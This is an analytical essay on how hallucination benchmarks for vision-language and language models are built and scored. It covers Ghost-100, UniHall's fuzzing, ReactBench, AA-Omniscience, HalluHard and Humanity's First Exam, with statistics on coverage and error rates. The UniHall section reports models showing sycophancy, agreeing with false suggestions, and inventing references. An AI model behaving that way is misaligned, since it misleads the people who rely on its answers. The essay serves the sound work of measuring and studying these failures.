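A question can also be impossible to answer because the picture lacks the necessary evidence. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated 800 pictures of this kind for a benchmark called Ghost-100. The pictures show name badges with unreadable text, clocks with no readable time, and scenes missing an expected object, such as a speaker without a microphone. The researchers paired each picture with five prompts of increasing pressure and tested nine open-weight models.

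Stronger pressure usually led to more hallucination. Between the mildest and the strongest prompts, the rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. But Gemma-4-E4B's rate peaked at 13.5% at the middle level and fell to 0.1% at the strongest. These rates are approximate, since the paper's text and summary table give different averages for some models.

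The prompts in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark change the task as well as the tone, although the paper describes tone as the only thing that changes. For a badge, the mildest prompt is a yes/no question about whether the name is clearly visible, while the other four call for the name itself. Under the strongest prompt about objects, the model must answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. It seems wrong to count compliance with that instruction as a hallucination caused by tone. A cleaner test would keep the request the same and change only its politeness or urgency.

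Ghost-100 also has no readable badges or clocks, so a model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score. KnowHal avoids this by including true questions. Also, 83 of the 800 pictures failed an automatic check for whether they met their own specification, including 22% of those in the category where a person's behaviour implies an object.

### UniHall's nine kinds of hallucination

UniHall, the benchmark in the fuzzing paper by Zhou and colleagues, tests both familiar and neglected kinds of hallucination. It has 900 yes/no questions and 1,270 items that call for free-form answers, for a total of 2,170. Ten annotators rewrote material from existing benchmarks, including BEAF and medical collections, in a common format. Each item has a risk level from 1 to 5 for the harm a wrong answer could do, so evaluators can give dangerous mistakes more weight.

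The taxonomy has three groups of three. Object hallucinations concern what exists, its attributes and its relations. Instruction hallucinations include distorting the user's context, answering a question that should be refused, and agreeing with a false suggestion (sycophancy). Knowledge hallucinations are false facts, invented references and invented details. The table shows the percentage of responses that the main automatic metric marked as hallucinated:

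| Kind | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Existence | 9.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |
| Attribute | 27.8 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| Relation | 27.0 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 37.0 |
| Context | 25.9 | 20.6 | 27.1 | 25.3 |
| Refusal | 88.0 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Sycophancy | 11.5 | 17.0 | 21.5 | 30.5 |
| Detail | 26.0 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Fact | 17.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
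| Reference | 38.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| All items | 29.8 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 32.2 |

On UniHall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 9.5% of the items about whether an object exists, but on 88% of the items it should have refused to answer. A benchmark with only existence questions, like POPE, would leave out this model's worst category and make it look better than all three larger models in the table. The 200 refusal items make up 9% of UniHall but account for 27% of the model's recorded hallucinations. Without them, its overall rate would be 23.9% instead of 29.8%.

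However, the refusal figures may be too high. Zhou and colleagues found that the metric agreed with human labels on 74% of responses. The metric flagged 90.5% of the hallucinations that people found, with an F1 of 68.3, so its precision must have been about 55%. Together, these figures imply that people found hallucinations in roughly 31% of the labelled responses, while the metric flagged about 51%.

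Several LLaVA and InternVL models have a hallucination rate of exactly 100% in the refusal category, or 200 hallucinations on 200 items. They may in fact answer every question. In one example, a model is asked for the last digit of pi and answers "7". But the scoring may also mark some proper refusals as hallucinations, and the published agreement figures don't separate refusal from the other categories.

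Results for the same model on Ghost-100 suggest another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated in 23% to 42% of cases, depending on the prompt, although every picture lacked the evidence for a positive answer. The questions that a model should refuse evidently vary widely, from what an unreadable badge says to what the last digit of pi is. UniHall has some items for each of its nine kinds of hallucination, but 200 items may not represent all the impossible questions that people ask.

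### Sorting items by cause

Perception aspects and hallucination types describe what a model gets wrong. A builder could instead sort situations by why models go wrong, which might reveal gaps that a list of aspects would miss. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, chose four suspected causes and built a task for each:

- Objects that usually occur together. An editor removes one of them, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and the questions are about the missing object.
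- Expectations learned from text. The editor gives a squirrel spiky quills in place of soft grey fur.
- Weak comparison between pictures. The model has to find what changed between two versions of a scene.
- Weak perception of fine detail. The model counts many objects of one kind, such as 18 cranes.

The benchmark has 50,012 questions about 4,678 pictures, most of them edited photographs. The best of the 13 models tested, Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking, got a weighted score of 65.3 out of 100. All 13 have downloadable weights, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

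Question format mattered at least as much as the suspected cause. Average accuracy on short free answers was between 19% and 28% in all four tasks, compared with 59% to 67% on yes/no questions. When questions offered two wrong alternatives, such as whether there were wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard, models averaged only 31.6% for missing objects and 22.5% for altered attributes. Like KnowHal's false-premise questions, these require the model to reject what the question assumes. Accuracy in both tasks was highest when the question mentioned what is normally true, which the researchers had expected to mislead models.

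Writing out the reasoning before answering helped most models notice altered attributes but usually made counting worse. Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct improved by 8 points on altered attributes, while Qwen3VL-4B's accuracy on counting fell from 66.7% to 46.6%.

Designing a task around a cause doesn't establish that it produces the wrong answers. A model may report wheels on the edited skateboard because it expects them, or because it can't see the underside well. Asking about an equally small object that nobody would expect there could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers also had a language model sort wrong answers into finer sub-causes using the tested model's written reasoning, and it placed at least 94.9% of them in each task. This shows that the categories are easy to apply, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the tested model reached its answer.

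### Sampling situations and searching for failures

These newer benchmarks mostly select for difficulty. MIOH uses scenes chosen to mislead, KnowHal's annotators removed samples that were too easy, and ReactBench's questions are meant to induce hallucination. Other researchers go further and use software to search for failures.

AutoHallusion identifies the objects a model associates with a scene, then inserts an unlikely object or removes an expected one and generates questions about the result. Wu and colleagues reported that it induced hallucinations with success rates of about 98%.

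UniHall's second part borrows fuzzing from software testing, where testers feed a program many altered inputs to see what makes it fail. The system alters the picture, the prompt or both, for example with irrelevant text or visual distractions, while trying to keep the right answer the same. It tries combinations of alterations on a fifth of the items, identifies which combinations produce the most hallucination for each type of question, and applies those combinations to the benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate rose from 29.8% to 36.5%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.2% to 34.2%. The altered prompts were on average about 17 times as long as the originals.

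One confirmed failure from a search is enough to prove that a weakness exists, provided that the reference answer is still right after the changes. But a search can't measure how often the weakness appears in use, because it picks situations that are likely to cause failure, whether or not users ever encounter them.

A simple model shows how little a success rate reveals. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of all variants of a scene, and that a search tries k independent variants and succeeds if any of them causes a failure. Then:

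success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 200, the success rate is 98%. For a model that fails ten times as often, it is nearly 100%. The search would make the two models look almost equally bad, although users would see very different error rates. Real searches don't try variants at random, and a better search would raise the success rate further even if the model stayed the same.

An evaluator could correct for bias in the search by giving less weight to situations that the search over-represents. This requires knowing how likely the search was to pick each situation and how often that situation occurs in use. The second probability is usually unknown, and no weighting can make up for ordinary situations that the search never tries.

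Searching for failures is useful because random samples miss rare ones. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one picture in 10,000, a random test of 3,000 pictures has about a 74% chance of containing no example of it. An app that handles a million pictures a day would produce about 100 such mistakes daily. For a developer who wants to fix the problem before release, an example of the mistake is more useful than a precise average from a sample that contains none. This is also the best argument for Zhou and colleagues' complaint that fixed benchmarks miss the long tail.

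An evaluator can combine the two approaches by searching first and then sampling. For example, if fuzzing shows that long, irrelevant passages in a prompt make a model hallucinate, the evaluator can measure the failure rate on a random sample of real prompts with such passages and check usage records to see how common such prompts are.

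## What a score says about a model's reliability

Usage records can also turn a benchmark's results into an estimate for real use. Let w_k be the share of use that falls into situation k, and e_k the model's error rate there. Then:

overall error in use = Σ w_k e_k

A benchmark's average is the same kind of sum, but with the share of its items, b_k, in place of w_k:

benchmark error = Σ b_k e_k

The two differ by Σ (b_k − w_k) e_k. This difference is certain to be zero only if the benchmark has the same mix of situations as real use, or if the model does equally well in all of them.

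Benchmark builders rarely choose their mix of questions to match how people use models. HQH has 500 questions for each of its eight aspects, and Dysca has ten times as many questions about gender as about TV shows. The mix can greatly change a model's overall hallucination rate. On UniHall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 88% of the questions it should have refused and on about 24% of the others, so its overall rate would be 25% if questions it should refuse made up 1% of use and 43% if they made up 30%.

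### Situations without any items

The sum can't be completed if the benchmark has no items for some situations. Let c be the share of use that the benchmark covers, e the error rate there, and u the unknown error rate in the rest:

overall error = ce + (1 − c)u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall error rate lies between ce and ce + (1 − c). A model that makes errors in 5% of cases on a benchmark that covers 80% of use could therefore have an overall error rate from 4% to 24%. This assumes the benchmark's mix of cases matches real use within the covered part.

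This range is at least 1 − c wide, or 20 percentage points, however many items the benchmark has. With 1,000 independent items, sampling error widens it slightly, to about 3% to 25%, and with 100,000 it is almost exactly 4% to 24%. The covered share, c, is also an estimate, and if it were really 60%, the range would be 3% to 43%.

Only an assumption about the uncovered situations, or data from them, can narrow the range:

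| Assumption about the uncovered 20% | Overall error |
|---|---:|
| None | 4–24% |
| At most 30%, the rate in the worst covered category | 4–10% |
| Between one and three times the covered rate | 5–7% |
| The same as the covered rate | 5% |

Anyone who quotes a benchmark's error rate as the model's error rate is assuming, usually without saying so, that the model fails equally often on cases the benchmark leaves out. Assuming that no untested category is worse than the worst tested one looks more cautious but can still fail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an 88% error rate on UniHall's refusal items. Without those items, its worst category would be invented references, at 38.5%, and nothing in the remaining scores would suggest a rate as high as 88%.

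A small random sample from the uncovered part is better than any of these assumptions. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 cases and finds 12 errors. The 95% confidence interval for u runs from about 6% to 18%, which puts the overall error between about 5% and 8%. Those 100 cases would narrow the range for the overall error far more than another 100,000 from the covered part.

Ranking two models can be safer than estimating their error rates. Suppose a second model makes errors in 10% of the covered cases. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, which overlaps with the first model's range. But for the second model to be better overall, its error rate in the uncovered cases would have to be more than 20 points lower than the first model's. An evaluator who finds that implausible can trust the ranking without knowing either model's true error rate.

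### A ranking that depends on the mix of questions

Which of two models scores higher on SHALE can depend on how many questions start with a misleading sentence. Yan and colleagues found that InternLM-XComposer2 answered 92.2% of undisturbed discriminative questions correctly, and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B answered 69.8%. When the questions started with a misleading sentence, the scores were 34.9% and 64.1%, respectively.

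Let x be the share of questions that start this way, and assume that all others are undisturbed. The models are equally accurate when:

0.922(1 − x) + 0.349x = 0.698(1 − x) + 0.641x

This gives x = 0.224/(0.224 + 0.292), or about 43%. XComposer2 is better below that share, and InstructBLIP above it.

Few apps will have misleading statements in as many as 43% of questions, so XComposer2 is probably the better choice of the two. But five of SHALE's 11 conditions (45%) include a misleading sentence. An average that weighted all the conditions equally would put InstructBLIP ahead, 66.0% to 60.2%. A reader who saw only that average would pick InstructBLIP, which scores 22 points lower on ordinary questions.

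Models with similar scores on ordinary questions change places much sooner:

| Better on undisturbed items | Better after a misleading sentence | Lead on undisturbed items | Lead after a misleading sentence | Share at which the order changes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 22.4 | 29.2 | 43% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1.2 | 5.7 | 17% |
| InternVL3-14B | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.6 | 11.1 | 5% |
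| InternLM-XComposer2 | DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 0.4% |

The leads in the table are in percentage points. A lead of 0.1 points is effectively a tie, so DeepSeek-VL2 is a safer choice than XComposer2 for almost any app. We would need usage data to settle the first comparison in the table, but we hardly need it for the last one.

These shares refer only to false statements. People also begin with true remarks, and a model that accepts them will do well on those questions. SHALE takes its misleading sentences from the wrong answers, so it can measure the harm of accepting what the user says but not the benefit.

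### Whether generated pictures can stand in for photographs

Reweighting helps only if the error rate measured for each situation is accurate. For a generated benchmark, this requires a model to do about as well on a generated picture of a kettle as on a photograph of one.

Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that Dysca's pictures are good substitutes. The first compares how models rank on Dysca with how they rank on three benchmarks that don't use synthetic pictures. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between a model's two ranks, and Kendall's τ counts pairs of models:

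- ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), for n models
- τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Both are 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmark | ρ, all styles | τ, all styles | ρ, realistic styles | τ, realistic styles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMBench | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| OCRBench | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SeedBench-2 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

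Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models on Dysca, but each comparison includes only the models, subtasks and question types that both benchmarks share. They don't state how many models that leaves. The coefficients help narrow it down, because a small number of models can produce only certain values. The smallest number that fits both MMBench values is five, with the two benchmarks ranking two of the ten pairs of models in opposite order. The smallest number is also five for OCRBench, and it is seven for SeedBench-2. The numbers could be larger, and 16 would fit every value in the table. A perfect match on OCRBench would be remarkable with 16 models, but much less so with five.

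If there were only five models, the evidence is weak. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those have a ρ of at least 0.70 with any given ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree this well about 12% of the time. The chance is 4% for a ρ of 0.90, and roughly 15% for SeedBench-2's 0.46 with seven models.

Zhang and colleagues treat the higher correlations for realistic styles as further support. With so few models, the improvement on OCRBench would come from a single pair of models changing order, and the improvement on SeedBench-2 from two pairs out of 21. These correlations are therefore a very weak test of whether realistic pictures are better substitutes for photographs, though the idea makes sense.

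The second kind of evidence compares the pictures themselves. Zhang and colleagues took up to 3,000 images from each of nine benchmarks, turned them into CLIP embeddings and calculated the kernel maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets. It starts from a similarity k between two images, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For sets A and B:

squared distance = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

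If the two sets contain the same kinds of images, an image is as similar to images in the other set as to images in its own, so the result is close to zero.

Dysca's average distance to the other benchmarks was 0.22, the fifth lowest of the nine. Averages ranged from 0.15 for MMStar to 0.35 for MME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Dysca's results can reflect how models perform in the real world.

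Dysca's position in the middle shows only that its pictures are no more unusual than those of other benchmarks. It doesn't show that they resemble what users send, because none of the nine is a sample of that. MSCOCO, with its everyday photographs, probably comes closest, and Dysca's distance to it is 0.31. ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, is only 0.16 from MSCOCO, yet few people would say that science diagrams look more like everyday photographs than Dysca's pictures do. The distance may therefore depend on features that matter little to a viewer. CLIP embeddings can also miss small details, as Delisle and Perona's test showed, and those details often determine whether an answer is a hallucination.

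Neither kind of evidence shows whether models make errors at the same rate on generated pictures as on photographs. If every model made twice as many errors on generated pictures, the two rankings would still match perfectly. Yan and colleagues report strong correlations between SHALE and other hallucination benchmarks, but the Pearson coefficient they use would also be 1 in this case. Error rates can depend heavily on how a benchmark's pictures and questions are made. CogVLM's accuracy on ODE, for example, went from 41% to 93% between versions with different image generators. A builder could check the rates by matching each generated picture with a photograph of the same content, asking the same questions about both, and comparing the errors.

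### What a hallucination rate counts

The same answers can produce different "hallucination rates", depending on the denominator. Suppose a model gets ten questions, answers four correctly and three wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other three. Its three wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 43% of the answers it gave, and 50% of the questions it didn't get right.

The last definition is the one that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use for a text-only test of factual knowledge. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They sort answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a):

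- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. A model that declined every question would score zero on both, and that index score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested.

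Readers can calculate the other versions from the published accuracy and either the rate or the index. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong, of all not correct (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Wrong, of all right or wrong answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 50 |
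| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 |

These models are from 2025, so the table is useful for comparing definitions rather than for choosing a model today. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate by the official definition and the highest by the one in the last column. It declined or only partly answered about 62% of the questions, but more than half of the answers it did commit to were wrong. Readers who want a model that admits ignorance can use the official rate, while those deciding whether to believe an answer they already have need the last column.

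Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, use a different denominator again. Their 950 opening questions are about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model searches the web, reads the cited sources and checks a sample of up to five claims per response:

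hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge could verify

A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For coding, the hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call.

On HalluHard, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average hallucination rate of 79.5%, and GPT-5 with reasoning had 64.8%. The official AA-Omniscience results put them in the opposite order, at 26% and 81%. GPT-5's reasoning settings may have differed, but the tasks differ much more. In AA-Omniscience, models are told to answer only if they are confident, while in HalluHard they are asked for detailed answers with citations. If a model declines a HalluHard question, no claims are added to the denominator of its hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues also found that models decline far more often when the expected answer is short.

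The two question sets also represent different populations. Jackson and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics, using software that drew facts from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would know. Models answered without access to search. The six domains account for 44% of US wages, which makes the benchmark's purpose unusually clear, but that share doesn't measure how often people ask about those domains. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of reliable and unreliable models may not hold for question sets of a different difficulty. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, a mix that doesn't match what a typical user asks about.

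Tools and domains also change the rates considerably:

| Model | Average (%) | Coding (%) | Legal (%) | Medical (%) | Research (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |

The average weights the four domains equally. If the other three domains stay equally common, GPT-5.2 overtakes Claude Opus 4.5 with web search once coding exceeds about 53% of use. This calculation is rough because it mixes a rate per response with a rate per claim.

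A model's score also depends on the length of the conversation. In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes, while in coding they fell as the questions became narrower. An average over three turns therefore doesn't give the rate for either a single question or a long conversation. Reasoning settings also affect the score. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting.

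### Whether the score measures hallucination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have discussed it since the 1950s because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check a test against it. Nobody can directly observe a model's tendency to hallucinate either. An evaluator can see wrong answers, but they may come from poor visual perception, missing knowledge, a misunderstood question or a tendency to guess.

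In HalluHard's research domain, for example, 38.6% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a faulty reference, but 83.9% had content that the reference didn't support. Some of that content may well be true. If a model correctly explains a statistical method but cites the wrong paper for it, the claim counts as hallucinated. The wrong citation is a fault, especially for a reader who wants to follow it, but the score doesn't mean that 83.9% of the model's statements about research were false.

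The usual way to test a measure's construct validity is to check that it agrees with tests of the same quality and agrees less with tests of different ones. SHALE's correlation with other hallucination benchmarks is evidence of the first, but it is weaker than it looks. Benchmarks can also agree because they share a flaw, such as rewarding models that tend to answer "yes", or because better models do better at nearly everything. Dysca's agreement with MMBench is similarly ambiguous, because MMBench is a general test of what models can do with images.

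Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B did well on the Omniscience Index although newer models beat it on most general tests, while MiniMax M2 did poorly on it despite doing well on a general index. The Omniscience Index therefore measures something other than general ability, namely a combination of knowledge and caution. Two models can reach the same score in different ways. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly scores 0, as does one that answers 5% correctly, 5% incorrectly and declines the rest.

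HQM's criterion validity compares automatic marks with human marks for the same responses, so it doesn't show whether a benchmark's scores predict how often models make errors with real users. A more direct test would have people check a random sample of several models' answers to real users, then see which benchmark best predicts the error rates.

### Being right on average and being right every time

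A model that is right 97% of the time could fail on the same 3% of questions every time, or fail occasionally on any question. Its average score would be the same in both cases, but a user would notice the difference. Asking a question twice and comparing the answers would catch many of the errors in the second case but wouldn't help in the first.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures both accuracy and consistency. The benchmark has 544 simple questions, 316 of them with images. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or colours. Each model answers every question six times.

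If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are right, which is the family's consistency score. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers has an accuracy of 95.8% but a consistency of 33%.

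| Model | Accuracy on one try (%) | All 16 answers right (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The top five models, shown in the first five rows, average 85.8% on consistency, but someone who asks one of them a single question from the benchmark has about a 97% chance of getting a right answer. The consistency score matters for someone building a product that performs the same simple task repeatedly. Requiring 32 answers per question instead of 16 would lower that score further.

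These models are more consistent than their accuracy alone would suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right 80.5% of the time, because its errors cluster on particular questions. If they were spread at random, the figure would be about 49% (0.956^16). Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got wrong sometimes.

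A model that failed one question in a family was, surprisingly, only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version of the question. That version accounted for 78 wrong attempts, and the other three versions together for 11. This is a problem for coverage grids with one item per cell, because a model may pass that item and fail one that differs only in its details.

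### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. If the 20 tries were independent, a question that each model fails 5% of the time had a 64% chance of being kept, and one that each model fails 0.5% of the time had about a 10% chance. The benchmark therefore contains far more questions that models answer unreliably than a random sample of simple questions would, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

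In the weighted sum, the exam estimates e_k, the error rate on questions of this kind, but not w_k, their share of the questions in an app. If a model had an error rate of 3% on the exam and never failed on other simple questions, its error rate on an app's simple questions would be 0.06% if 2% of them were of this kind, and 1.5% if 50% were. Counting the candidate questions that no model failed would give a rough idea of this share, at least for the kinds of question the researchers thought of.

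The selection matters less when comparing models. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting the questions, so the initial selection relied on failures by earlier models. Questions that those earlier models failed might still be harder for newer models from the same company. The researchers also used the tested models' answers to help audit the questions and decide which variant to drop from each family. Unless the audit had flagged a variant, they dropped the one that models passed most often, so the final questions may lean slightly towards ones the tested models failed.

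The exam also helps check the quality of generated pictures, since Google's Gemini models made most of its images. The 315 human candidates were most accurate on the vision questions, getting 84% right, while models were least accurate there. If the pictures were badly drawn, people should have had trouble with them too. Visual errors such as miscounted objects made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

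How hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a model will handle a situation the benchmark doesn't cover just because it looks easy.

People working alone with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made it into the final exam, less often than the top models on a single try. Each person answered only the first question in each family, and only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

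### When a test finds no failures

For most of the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found no family in which the model was likely to fail all 16 attempts. The observed rate of complete failure was zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 2.7%.

A simple calculation gives a similar limit. If a model fails on a share p of all cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

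(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−np). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 136 families, the upper limit is 3/136, or 2.2%. Kelly and colleagues' limit is slightly higher because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% of the probability at that end.

| Independent cases without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
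|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 9% | 90,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row uses what appears to be the number of undisturbed sports items in SHALE, which is 32. A model that got all 32 right could still be wrong about one sports question in eleven. The second row uses the number of photographs in POPE rather than the number of questions (3,000), because n should be the effective sample size.

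The rule also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the situations the claim is about. If a benchmark covers 80% of use and a model passes 3,000 independent items without a failure, its error rate in the covered part is probably below 0.1%. But the model could fail every time in the other 20%, so its overall error rate could be as high as 20.1%.

### What an evaluation report has to state

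A reader can check a claim about reliability only if the evaluator reports four things:

- The population. This includes the users, the kinds of input, the language, the length of the conversation, and the model's tools and reasoning settings.
- The weights. The evaluator should give the share of each situation in the benchmark and, if known, in real use, along with the denominator of every rate.
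- The empty cells. The evaluator should list them and estimate how common those situations are in use.
- The uncertainty. Confidence intervals should allow for related items, and known label or judge errors need a separate estimate.

For the model with a 5% error rate, a claim of this kind could read: "On questions about a single photograph, which made up 80% of requests in October, the model was wrong in 5% of 1,000 randomly sampled cases (95% interval 3.6% to 6.4%). We did not test questions about several photographs, so the model's overall error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 25%." This is less impressive than "95% accurate", but a reader could check it.

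The evaluator should also publish the error rate and the number of independent items for each situation, so that readers can apply their own weights. If n_k is the number of independent items in situation k, the standard error of the weighted result is:

√(Σ w_k² e_k(1 − e_k) / n_k)

A situation with few items and a large weight can account for most of this sum. For example, DeepSeek-VL2's sports score on SHALE seems to be based on 32 items. If half of an app's questions were about sports, those 32 items would give the overall estimate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, even if the model's reliability on the other half were known exactly.

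Existing benchmarks meet these requirements unevenly. Kelly and colleagues describe how they selected their questions, give results by question type and calculate confidence intervals that account for related questions, but they have no data on how common such questions are in actual use. Yan and colleagues publish separate scores for each of SHALE's conditions, so a reader can work out that the ranking of two models reverses at 43%. They give no confidence intervals, so the published table doesn't show how precise that 43% is.
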